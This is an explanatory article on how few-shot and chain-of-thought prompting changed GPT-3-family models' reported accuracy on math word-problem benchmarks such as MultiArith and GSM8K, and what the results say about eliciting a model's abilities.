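# Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting of GPT-3 on math problems: the reported accuracies and what they show about finding a model's abilities

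## What were GPT-3, the math tests and the ways of prompting it?

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Over the next two years, researchers tested it and its close successors on thousands of math word problems and found that accuracy depended heavily on the text they put around each problem. In the best-known case, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question raised one GPT-3 model's accuracy on a set of school problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to the model itself.

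### How a language model produces an answer

A language model continues a piece of text, called the prompt. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on all the tokens so far. A program picks one of them, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so what the model has already written is part of the input for what it writes next. This repeats until the model produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit.

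The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model of its type, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced it. The prompt and the continuation together must fit into 2,048 tokens, which limits how many solved examples a prompt can hold.

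A model's answers also depend on how each next token is picked. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability given everything before it, which corresponds to a temperature of 0 in OpenAI's interface. At higher temperatures, less probable tokens are sometimes picked, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. The main studies of GPT-3 on math used greedy decoding, which gives the model one attempt per problem. A model that would reach the right answer in 40 out of 100 random draws therefore gets either full credit for that problem or none.

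### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

The two ways to change how such a model behaves are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen data, which changes the weights. Brown and colleagues wrote that it usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples per task. Prompting changes only the text given to the model and leaves the weights as they were, so the model keeps no trace of one prompt when it receives the next.

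Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. A model without it continues the text it is given, so it may follow a math question with another math question. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets rephrased as instructions. With no examples in either model's prompt, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, all from kinds of task excluded from its training.

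OpenAI trained GPT-3 itself in a similar way, using human judgments of its outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues had people compare the resulting model, InstructGPT, with the original. The judges preferred InstructGPT's output about 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when the original had a few examples in its prompt. These preferences were about general requests, not math, but they suggest that a better prompt can make up for some missing training. Most of the famous math figures come from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version, rather than the 2020 original, which OpenAI's interface listed as davinci.

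### Four ways to ask one question

Here is a sample problem: *A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left?* It needs two steps, 6 × 8 = 48 and 48 − 19 = 29. For the formats that include solved examples, the one shown below is a similar problem about a grower who packs 5 crates of 9 pears and gives away 12, leaving 33.

| Format | Text before the question | Text after the question | What the model has to write |
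|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | "The answer is" | "29" |
| Few-shot | The pear problem and others like it, each with a bare answer: "The answer is 33." | None | "The answer is 29." |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | The same problems with their steps: "5 crates of 9 pears hold 45 pears. 45 − 12 = 33. The answer is 33." | None | "6 trays of 8 rolls make 48 rolls. 48 − 19 = 29. The answer is 29." |
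| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | None | "Let's think step by step." | The steps, and then "29" in reply to a second prompt |

Zero-shot prompting asks the question with no solved examples. In the version that Kojima and colleagues used for math, the prompt ends with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", so the model must give the number immediately. This is direct answering, in which the model has to get from the question to 29 without writing the intermediate result, 48.

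Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples, with answers but no working, before the question. The examples show the type of task and the form the answer should take, but the model still answers directly. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, while the later math studies mostly used eight.

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting adds the reasoning steps to each example. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the format in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for every math test except a multiple-choice one. Because the examples show steps and then an answer, the most likely continuation after a new question follows the same pattern.

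Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason in steps without showing it any examples. It takes two runs of the model. In the first, the prompt is the question plus "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out its working. In the second, the prompt is all of that text plus "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model gives the number. The few-shot formats need no second run, since their examples already end in "The answer is". Kojima and colleagues capped the output at 128 tokens for the GPT-3 models, so the working had to fit into roughly a hundred words.

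Comparing zero-shot with zero-shot chain-of-thought, or few-shot with few-shot chain-of-thought, isolates the effect of the written steps. Kojima and colleagues took their eight examples from Wei and colleagues and used them in both few-shot formats, so the main difference between those two prompts is the steps. Comparing plain zero-shot with few-shot chain-of-thought gives the largest difference in accuracy, but it mixes the effect of the steps with the effect of the examples. The meaning of "zero-shot" also varies slightly between papers. For Brown and colleagues, a zero-shot prompt includes a plain-language instruction describing the task, whereas the zero-shot math prompt of 2022 had only the question and the answer cue.

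### The math tests

MultiArith, the test behind the 17.7% and 78.7% accuracies, is easy for people. Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, collected its 600 problems from a website of school worksheets. There are 100 problems for each of six combinations of two operations, such as addition followed by subtraction. The solution to each problem uses every number given. The baker's problem is about as difficult as these.

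GSM8K is harder and more varied. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write roughly 8,500 new problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, 16 people share four batches of two dozen cookies each, and the solver has to find how many each person eats. This takes three steps and knowing that a dozen is twelve. The creators thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem, and estimated that fewer than 2% contain serious errors. Most of the problems are for training, and the prompting studies scored models on the 1,319 in the test file.

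SVAMP has 1,000 problems at the level of fourth grade or below. None needs more than two operations, and about three quarters need only one, so the difficulty is in reading the problem, and writing out the steps helps less here. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, built the set by making small changes to 100 existing problems. For example, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. If the question is changed from how many pens Jack has now to how many Mary has, the solution changes from subtraction to addition.

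AQuA consists of algebra questions with five answer options, in the style of the GMAT and GRE, the entrance exams for American business and graduate schools. A typical question asks for the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of cards. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling and colleagues collected about 34,000 such questions and paid online workers to write about 70,000 similar ones. Cobbe and colleagues criticized the set for repetitive templates and poor quality control. The prompting studies used a test set of 254 questions, so each question changes the score by about 0.4 percentage points. Random guessing would score about 20%, which is not true of any other test here.

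The problems in MATH are much harder. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, set aside 5,000 of them for testing, and graded them all from 1 to 5 for difficulty. One problem asks for the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions of x² + 2x = i. To get a rough human baseline, they gave several university students 20 problems each, with an hour and no calculator. A student who did not like mathematics got 8 right, while a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 and missed the other two through small arithmetic errors.

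### How the researchers marked the answers

Accuracy on all five tests is the share of problems on which the model's final answer exactly matches the correct one. The working is not graded, so a model can get a problem right through bad reasoning, but this seems to be rare when it must produce a number rather than choose from listed options. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K solutions by LaMDA, a Google model, and found only one or two that had reached the answer by luck.

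The program that marks the answers needs a rule for finding them in the model's text. On number problems without examples in the prompt, Kojima and colleagues took the first number after the answer cue. If the model had replied to the baker's problem with "48 − 19 = 29", the program would have taken 48 as the answer and marked it wrong. For the few-shot formats, they took what followed the words "The answer is". MATH needs more elaborate rules because its answers can be fractions or formulas. The model has to put its answer in a marked box, and the program treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same and ignores spaces and units.

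### Scores and abilities

A model's ability is what it could do under some method of prompting, so its score under one method can understate its ability. If GPT-3 gets the baker's problem wrong in the zero-shot format, the failure shows that it did not produce 29 straight after the cue. It might still have reached 29 by working out 48 first, and the only way to find out is to use a prompt that lets it write 48 down. Researchers call the search for a method that brings out an ability "elicitation".

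This makes a low score weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Brown and colleagues noted in 2020 that the zero-shot format can be "unfairly hard", because without an example even a person may not know what form of answer to give. Kojima and colleagues took their own result as a hint that the models have "untapped and understudied" capabilities.

High scores can mislead too. Patel and colleagues deleted the question from each problem in MAWPS, a collection that includes MultiArith, and left only the story. The best of three solvers still got 77.7% right, compared with 88.7% when the questions were included. It had evidently learned patterns in the wording of the stories, and its accuracy fell to 43.8% on SVAMP. Those solvers were much smaller than GPT-3 and had trained on similar problems, so the result does not directly apply to GPT-3. But it does show that a high score is evidence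 of the ability being tested only if shortcuts cannot produce the same score.

The definition of ability also includes the words "some method", but not every method should count. Putting the answer in the prompt would prove nothing, and fine-tuning on thousands of similar problems might well create the ability rather than reveal it. Solved examples in a prompt fall somewhere in between. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from such examples or recognizes one from its training.

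## How did GPT-3 do on math before chain-of-thought prompting?

The first math results for GPT-3 were on plain arithmetic, not word problems. They give some evidence on whether solved examples teach a model a task or help it recognize one. Brown and colleagues tested ten kinds of question, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with 2,000 random questions of each kind. GPT-3 had to answer without working through intermediate steps.

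### Arithmetic without working

The table lists the full 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy on five of the ten tasks. One-shot means one solved example, and few-shot here means 50.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
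| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 9.8% | 14.3% | 21.3% |

A single example in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%. One solved sum doesn't explain how to add, so it is likely that GPT-3 could already add and that the example made it clear that a bare number should come next. Brown and colleagues interpreted their results in roughly this way, writing that adaptation to the task, "or at the very least recognition of the task", seems to be important for getting the sums right.

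In another test by Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 had to recover a word after a program had put random punctuation or spaces between its letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Such puzzles are probably rare in ordinary text, so the researchers took the rise as a sign that the model does learn some tasks from the prompt. It may also learn part of how to do larger sums this way. One example is enough to show the format, but going from one to 50 nearly doubled accuracy on four-digit addition.

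To check whether GPT-3 was recalling sums from its training text, Brown and colleagues searched that text for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17 of the additions (0.8%), and a similar search found 2 of 2,000 subtractions. The search would have missed sums in other layouts, such as columns or tables, but memory could explain an accuracy of 80% only if the search had missed nearly all the sums that were there. In its wrong answers, GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was calculating rather than remembering.

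The task in the last row of the table is the closest to a word problem. GPT-3 had to evaluate expressions with one-digit numbers and brackets, such as 6+(4\*8). Even with 50 examples, it got only 21.3% right, while scoring 100% on two-digit addition. Some of the difficulty is multiplication, since 9\*(7+5) requires 9 × 12. But the model also had to do both operations before it wrote the first token of its answer, without writing down the intermediate result. Brown and colleagues took the 21.3% as an encouraging sign of "some robustness beyond just single operations". With hindsight, it looks more like an early measurement of a difficulty that writing out the steps would later reduce.

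GPT-3 could do better than its few-shot results. Users soon found that it did much better on large numbers when they were written with commas, because the commas change how the digits divide into tokens. More examples sometimes lowered accuracy. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got 73.0% on two-digit addition with one example but only 55.5% with 50. Its few-shot accuracy was below 10% on everything other than two-digit addition and subtraction. The large jump in accuracy from that model to GPT-3 gave some reason to hope that bigger models would simply become good at math.

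### Competition problems

Results on the MATH test the following year made that look unlikely. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved 5.2% of the competition problems. Their prompt contained eight problems with final answers but, for lack of space, no solutions. They also capped the output at 20 tokens, which is enough for a fraction or a short formula but not for any real working. So the 5.2% measures how often GPT-3 could answer a competition problem more or less immediately.

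Much smaller models did just as well after suitable training. Hendrycks and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, on about 5 million computer-generated exercises and over 100,000 from the teaching website Khan Academy, then fine-tuned them on MATH itself. The smallest version, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 6.9%. Even on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, the largest version got only about 15%.

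Hendrycks and colleagues also found that having a model write out its steps lowered its accuracy. During fine-tuning, they used an equal mix of problems followed by "Final Answer:" and the bare answer, and problems followed by "Full Solution:" and the complete working. They could then get either kind of response from the same model by choosing the label. The largest GPT-2 scored 6.9% with "Final Answer:" and 5.3% with "Full Solution:", a difference of about 80 problems out of 5,000. Its written solutions were often relevant to the question, but many of the steps made no sense.

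Their explanation was a snowballing effect, in which a mistake early in a solution derails the rest. This is plausible, but they offered it only as a hypothesis, and another of their experiments suggests that the models' own earlier mistakes were not the only problem. They gave a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters the correct solution to each problem, with only the final answer missing, and it still got only about 40% right. Some of the final answers needed a little more work, but many could be read off the text just before.

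Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that their solutions could in principle still teach language models to write out their reasoning in such "scratch space" once the models' output became more reliable. They had run the comparison only on GPT-2, which has less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so it left open whether larger models would benefit. Training on the solutions did slightly raise the largest GPT-2's accuracy in direct answering, from 6.3% to 6.9%.

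### School problems, with fine-tuning and verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues got the opposite result on GSM8K later in 2021. They fine-tuned GPT-3-family models on its roughly 7,500 training problems, whose solutions are in ordinary sentences, so the models learned to write a solution before the answer. When they instead trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer directly, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

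There are a few likely reasons why steps helped here but hurt on MATH. The GSM8K problems are far easier, so each step is more likely to be right, and the model was four times the size of the largest GPT-2. The model also had a calculator. The training solutions contained specially marked calculations, and whenever the model wrote one during the test, a program filled in the result. A model that answers directly writes no calculations, so it presumably gets no such help. Some of the 15-point difference may therefore be due to the calculator rather than the steps themselves.

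The full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved about 33% of the test problems after fine-tuning, according to figures that Wei and colleagues later quoted for comparison with their own. This test was very different from few-shot prompting because reaching that score took thousands of training problems, written steps and a calculator.

Cobbe and colleagues mainly proposed adding a second model, called a verifier, that estimates whether a solution is correct. They first fine-tuned a model to write solutions, stopping early so that its solutions would stay varied. They then had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on these labels. On the test, the first model wrote 100 solutions per problem, and they used the one that the verifier scored highest. This raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy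 to about 55%. They estimated that verifiers improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger would.

The verifier can pick a right answer only if there is one among the 100 solutions, so the fine-tuned model must have produced the right answer at least once on at least 55% of the problems, even though a single attempt succeeded only about a third of the time. The single-attempt score had understated what the model could produce, though it took another trained model to find the good attempts. The verifier gave no benefit when there were few training problems, and with the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy started to fall when the verifier chose from more than about 400 solutions. Cobbe and colleagues thought this was because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier would rate highly.

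### Two extrapolations and what overtook them

Both groups estimated how large a model would have to be to do well without any new method. They assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that reaching 40% on MATH would take about 10³⁵ parameters, which they called impractical. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a fine-tuned model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, to reach 80% on GSM8K. They thought GPT-3 itself might reach 80% if it had at least 100 times as much training data.

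Both groups concluded that size alone would not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MATH would probably need "new algorithmic advancements", and noted that larger models were solving most other text-based tasks almost automatically. Because the trend was poor, Cobbe and colleagues looked for methods that improve faster with scale, such as verifiers.

This advice has held up well, but the numbers were badly off as forecasts of when models would reach these scores, because new methods arrived almost immediately. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) got 50.3% on MATH with Minerva, a Google model of 540 billion parameters. They trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write many step-by-step solutions to each problem, and took the most common answer.

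In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) reached 81.5% on GSM8K with two models of 1.3 billion parameters, each more than a hundred times smaller than GPT-3. One wrote solutions as short programs, and the other acted as verifier. Their training set had 12.3 million problems, over 1,600 times as many as GSM8K's own. This result fits Cobbe and colleagues' guess about data much better than their guess about parameters, although GPT-3.5, a far more capable model than either of the two, generated the problems and solutions.

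Cobbe and colleagues called their own extrapolation naive. It covered only one method, fine-tuning with a single attempt per problem, and made no claim about what a 175-billion-parameter model could do with other methods. Anyone who read it as a measure of how far language models were from grade-school math would have been wrong by four or five orders of magnitude, even about models that existed within a year or two.

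### Written steps before chain-of-thought

By the time these papers came out, some GPT-3 users had known for months that it did better at arithmetic when it worked in steps. Many of them had access only through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story. Its paid "Dragon" mode ran on a version of GPT-3. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, users of the game and of OpenAI's own interface discovered this in July 2020. GPT-3 would fail at a multiplication when they asked for the answer directly, but they could get it to solve the problem by setting up a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through it step by step.

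That account dates from years later, and Branwen is not neutral about it, since his own 2020 page on GPT-3 had highlighted the trick. But a LessWrong post from the same summer, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, is good evidence that people were doing something similar. Its writer wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, and began by asking it in AI Dungeon how to do this in two steps. The model got the first step wrong, then recovered after more prompting. The writer then split the work between two sessions. One repeatedly returned the first item of the remaining list, and the other kept a running total. A later comment on the post points out that The Atlantic covered this early example in April 2026.

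With prompting, GPT-3 could do simple additions but still failed on large ones. The full run needed two retries where the model had given no answer. The writer said that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that they had almost given up several times. Another user who pasted in the opening question got back the name of an imaginary function, `recursive_sum()`, instead of a sum.

This is evidence that written steps could help, but poor evidence of how much. Nobody ran a fixed set of problems with and without the steps, so there are no accuracies to compare. People shared the conversations that had gone well. The game also used a version of GPT-3 that its developers had fine-tuned on adventure stories. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that the most impressive examples will tend to be those in which it is hardest to see how much of the work the human is doing. In the list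 example, the human chose how to divide the task, carried results from one session to the other and decided when to try again. The experiments of 2022 were more convincing partly because a program added the same sentence to every question, which left no room for this kind of human help.

People drew very different conclusions about GPT-3 in 2020. In July, a writer on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2020) suggested that general intelligence might roughly mean passing the Turing test and solving general problems, and thought the AI Dungeon conversations already showed "preliminary versions of both". Brown and colleagues were more cautious about their own model. They reported that it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and that it seemed to have special difficulty with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

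Branwen argued that such failures prove little, because another prompt might succeed. As he put it, "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". This is logically correct, but people can also use it to excuse any failure. Someone who believes a model has an ability that no prompt has yet brought out still needs to provide evidence for it.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) wrote up some of this user knowledge in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They showed that a well-chosen zero-shot prompt could outperform a few-shot prompt, and argued that in such cases the examples serve to locate a task the model has already learned. This is a stronger version of what Brown and colleagues had said about recognition. They also recommended prompts that make the model break a problem into parts before giving a final answer, for instance by starting its response with "Let's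 solve this problem by splitting it into steps." This is very close to the sentence that Kojima and colleagues made famous a year later, but Reynolds and McDonell did not have a large measurement of its effect on math problems.

*Show Your Work* (2021) reported the first systematic measurements of how writing out steps affects language models' arithmetic. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results in a marked stretch of text, called a scratchpad, before giving the answer. For a long addition, the model worked from right to left and wrote down each digit and carry, so it didn't have to keep track of the carries internally. GPT-3 had often made mistakes with carrying in 2020. Scratchpads greatly improved accuracy on addition, on evaluating polynomials and on predicting what short computer programs would do.

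Nye and colleagues used Google's models instead of GPT-3, and mostly fine-tuned them, so their main results don't show that a prompt alone would have been enough. But they also found gains on some tasks when they put a few scratchpad examples in the prompt without fine-tuning the model. Their tasks had fixed procedures, while in a word problem the model must also work out which steps to take. Wei and colleagues tested word problems two months later, using only a prompt.

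## What did GPT-3 score with each kind of prompt?

### Eight examples with their steps

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues published the first version of their paper comparing few-shot prompting with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. They wrote eight examples by hand and did not tune them for accuracy. For AQuA, the multiple-choice test, they instead used four problems from its training set.

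The table gives the accuracy of text-davinci-002 on five math tests. ASDiv is a varied collection of grade-school word problems. The last column shows the accuracy after a program corrected the arithmetic in the model's working.

| Test | Few-shot | Few-shot chain-of-thought | Gain (points) | With calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% | 31.3 | 49.6% |
| MAWPS | 72.7% | 87.1% | 14.4 | 87.5% |
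| AQuA | 24.8% | 35.8% | 11.0 | 35.8% |
| SVAMP | 65.7% | 68.9% | 3.2 | 70.3% |
| ASDiv | 70.3% | 71.3% | 1.0 | 71.1% |

The gains are large on problems that need several steps and small elsewhere. The clearest example is MAWPS, whose score is the average of four sets of problems. MultiArith, the only set made up entirely of multi-step problems, accounts for the whole gain. Accuracy on MultiArith rose from 33.8% to 91.7%, while accuracy on the other three sets went from 90.9% to 88.8%, from 82.7% to 86.6% and from 83.3% to 81.3%, a very slight fall on average.

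High starting scores left little room for improvement on those three sets, but they can't explain the small gain on SVAMP, where the model still got a third of the problems wrong. Writing down the calculation doesn't help much if the model has misread the word problem. On AQuA, the few-shot score was only about five points better than guessing, and the 11-point gain amounts to 28 questions.

For the calculator column, a Python program recomputed every equation in the model's finished text and carried the corrected results into later equations. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, fixing about 36 of the roughly 700 problems the model had got wrong. In most of the remaining problems, the steps must have been wrong or incomplete.

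With eight examples, text-davinci-002 scored above the 33% that GPT-3 had reached after fine-tuning but below the 55% it reached with a verifier. The comparison is not quite fair, because text-davinci-002 is a later model than the one Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned. Still, the few-shot score of 15.6% would have greatly understated what the model could do. Wei and colleagues similarly treated accuracy without written steps as only a lower bound on what a large model can do.

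### One sentence and two calls to the model

Kojima and colleagues showed in May 2022 that most of this gain did not require any examples. For the baker's problem (6 trays of 8 rolls, of which 19 are sold), the two calls go as follows:

1. A program puts the letter Q before the problem and the letter A after it, then begins the answer with "Let's think step by step."
2. The model continues this text, using greedy decoding. It might write that 6 trays of 8 rolls make 48 rolls, and that 48 − 19 = 29.
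3. The program joins the first prompt and the model's working into one text, adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and sends all of it to the model again.
4. The model completes the sentence, perhaps with "29 rolls." The program deletes any commas, takes the first number it finds and compares it with the correct answer.

The second call is there because a model that has seen no examples can end its working in any form. The working usually contains several numbers, and a program can't easily pick out the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the added words are "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". Nobody reads or edits the working between the two calls, so any mistake remains when the model gives its answer. If the working hits the length limit, the model has to answer from the unfinished working.

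Kojima and colleagues compared this with the other formats on text-davinci-002, using one greedy attempt per problem. In the last row, they put "Let's think step by step" at the start of each example's worked answer.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Few-shot, eight examples | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought, eight examples | 93.0% | 48.7% |
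| Phrase and eight examples with steps | 92.8% | 51.5% |

On GSM8K, answer-only examples added 5.2 points to the zero-shot score, the phrase "Let's think step by step" alone added 30.3, and examples with steps added 38.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from the steps, which added 30.3 points without examples and 33.1 with them. The pattern was the same on MultiArith, where the corresponding gains were 16.1, 61.0 and 75.3 points.

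Giving the model more answer-only examples barely changed its accuracy. Going from two examples to eight raised accuracy on MultiArith from 33.7% to 33.8%, a difference of one problem, and left GSM8K at 15.6%. Wei and colleagues also tried 16 in preliminary experiments, and answer-only prompting still scored far below chain-of-thought prompting. Two examples are probably enough to show that the answer should be a bare number, and adding more doesn't show the model how to find the right one.

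More examples helped when they included steps. Going from two examples to eight raised accuracy from 84.8% to 93.0% on MultiArith and from 41.3% to 48.7% on GSM8K. With two examples, the GSM8K score was barely higher than the 40.7% GPT-3 got with the phrase "Let's think step by step" and no examples.

The errors that Kojima and colleagues found on MultiArith may explain why worked examples still helped. With the phrase alone, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then continued with unnecessary steps and ended with a wrong one. At other times it only restated the question. Worked examples show the model where to start and when to stop, so they probably prevent some of these failures. With examples, its errors tended to involve calculations on three numbers at once, such as (3 + 2) × 4.

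The phrase also had little effect on problems that don't need several steps. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on one set of simpler problems and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on another. It rose from 22.4% to 33.5% on AQuA, but only from 58.8% to 62.1% on SVAMP.

The size of the rise from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith depends slightly on the choice of baseline. When Kojima and colleagues shortened the zero-shot cue to "The answer is", accuracy without step-by-step reasoning rose to 22.7% on MultiArith and 12.5% on GSM8K. A similar change to the second call of their method made almost no difference (79.3% and 40.5%). With the shorter cues, the gain on MultiArith is 56.6 points rather than 61.0. "Let's think step by step" was also the best of the 16 phrases they tried on that test.

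### How closely the two papers agree

Both papers report text-davinci-002's accuracy with the same eight worked examples. On GSM8K, Wei and colleagues got 46.9% and Kojima and colleagues got 48.7%, a difference of about 24 problems. On MultiArith, they got 91.7% and 93.0% respectively. The two papers report identical few-shot scores for prompts whose examples give only the answers.

Small differences in the order of the examples or in how the program finds the answer could explain this. It doesn't matter for a gain of 30 points, but it does for the last row of the table, where adding the phrase to the worked examples raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered MultiArith accuracy by 0.2, each in a single run. These results are weak evidence that the phrase helps when the examples already show the steps.

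### Later methods

Researchers soon found ways to raise the scores further. Self-consistency picks the most common answer among many solutions to the same problem. Least-to-most prompting has the model list smaller questions before it answers the main one. In program-aided prompting, the model writes a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Complexity-based prompting uses examples with longer solutions.

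Most of this work used code-davinci-002, from OpenAI's Codex series for writing computer code. Some of the papers call it GPT-3, but it scored higher on these tests than text-davinci-002. Using their eight examples, Wei and colleagues measured 63.1% on GSM8K for code-davinci-002 and 46.9% for text-davinci-002. A fair comparison therefore sets each method against ordinary few-shot chain-of-thought on the same model, preferably from the same paper. The table does this for GSM8K.

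| Method | Model | Attempts per problem | Few-shot chain-of-thought | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | code-davinci-001 | 40 | 14.6% (one attempt) | 23.4% |
| Self-consistency | code-davinci-002 | 40 | 60.1% (one attempt) | 78.0% |
| Least-to-most | code-davinci-002 | 1 | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Program-aided | code-davinci-002 | 1 | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| Program-aided, with voting | code-davinci-002 | 40 | 78.0% | 80.4% |
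| Complexity-based | text-davinci-002 | 1 | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| Complexity-based, with voting | text-davinci-002 | 50 | 64.0% | 72.6% |
| Complexity-based, with voting | code-davinci-002 | 50 | 74.6% | 82.9% |

#### Voting among solutions

The largest gain came from changing how the answer is chosen. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) kept the original eight examples but replaced greedy decoding with 40 random samples at a temperature of 0.7. They then took the most common final answer, regardless of the working. As well as improving accuracy on GSM8K, this raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 96.2% to 100% on MultiArith, from 75.8% to 86.8% on SVAMP and from 39.8% to 52.0% on AQuA.

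Voting helps because many different solutions can lead to the same answer. The probability that the model ends with an answer *a* is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions *r* that end in it:

P(*a*) = Σ P(*r*, *a*), summed over every *r*

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of writing one particular wrong solution to the baker's problem, and a 3% chance of writing each of 20 correct solutions that differ in their wording. Greedy decoding may well follow the wrong solution, even though the model has a 60% chance of ending with the correct answer, 29. A vote over 40 samples is a simple way to find the answer with the highest total probability.

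Wang and colleagues give an example from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. The problem asks how far Henry rode between his two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, if he stopped after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 60 − 20 = 40. One sampled solution subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both got the correct answer, 25.

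Voting needs no trained verifier, unlike the method of Cobbe and colleagues, but it fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. It also takes 40 times as much computation as a single sample, though Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 samples give most of the benefit. They also tried picking the solution that code-davinci-001 gave the highest probability, but this helped much less than voting, so the model's probabilities were a poor guide to which solutions were right.

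#### Smaller questions

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wanted models to solve problems harder than the ones in the prompt. Their GSM8K prompt had a single two-step example, in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The example first lists two questions (how many apples Anna has, and how many they have together) and then gives their answers in order. For comparison, they used the same example without the list of questions.

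Least-to-most prompting scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary chain-of-thought overall, but the gain was larger on long problems. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems that take at least five steps to solve, and fell from 76.7% to 74.5% on two-step problems. The overall advantage disappeared when Zhou and colleagues used better examples, several problems from GSM8K's training set. Ordinary chain-of-thought then scored 68.6% and least-to-most 68.0%.

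A mistake in one of those prompts affected accuracy more than the method did. In an early version of the chain-of-thought prompt, one of the four examples left out its last step, so it gave 17 instead of 3 as the answer. Accuracy was 62.8% with this mistake and 68.6% after the researchers corrected it.

Zhou and colleagues also report that when a person correctly broke down the GSM8K problems the model had failed, it could solve nearly all of them. This suggests that its main difficulty was planning the solution, but it isn't good evidence that the model could solve these problems itself because, as they acknowledge, anyone who can break a problem down correctly has more or less solved it.

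#### Programs

In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), the examples in the prompt are short Python programs. For the baker's problem, the model would write lines that set the number of trays to 6 and the rolls per tray to 8, multiply them and subtract 19. A Python interpreter then runs the program and produces the answer, so the model never writes 48 or 29.

The benefit is much clearer with large numbers. Gao and colleagues made a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% with ordinary chain-of-thought, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 chain-of-thought solutions they compared with those for the original questions, the steps were worded nearly identically, so the model had mostly kept the right plan but made arithmetic errors.

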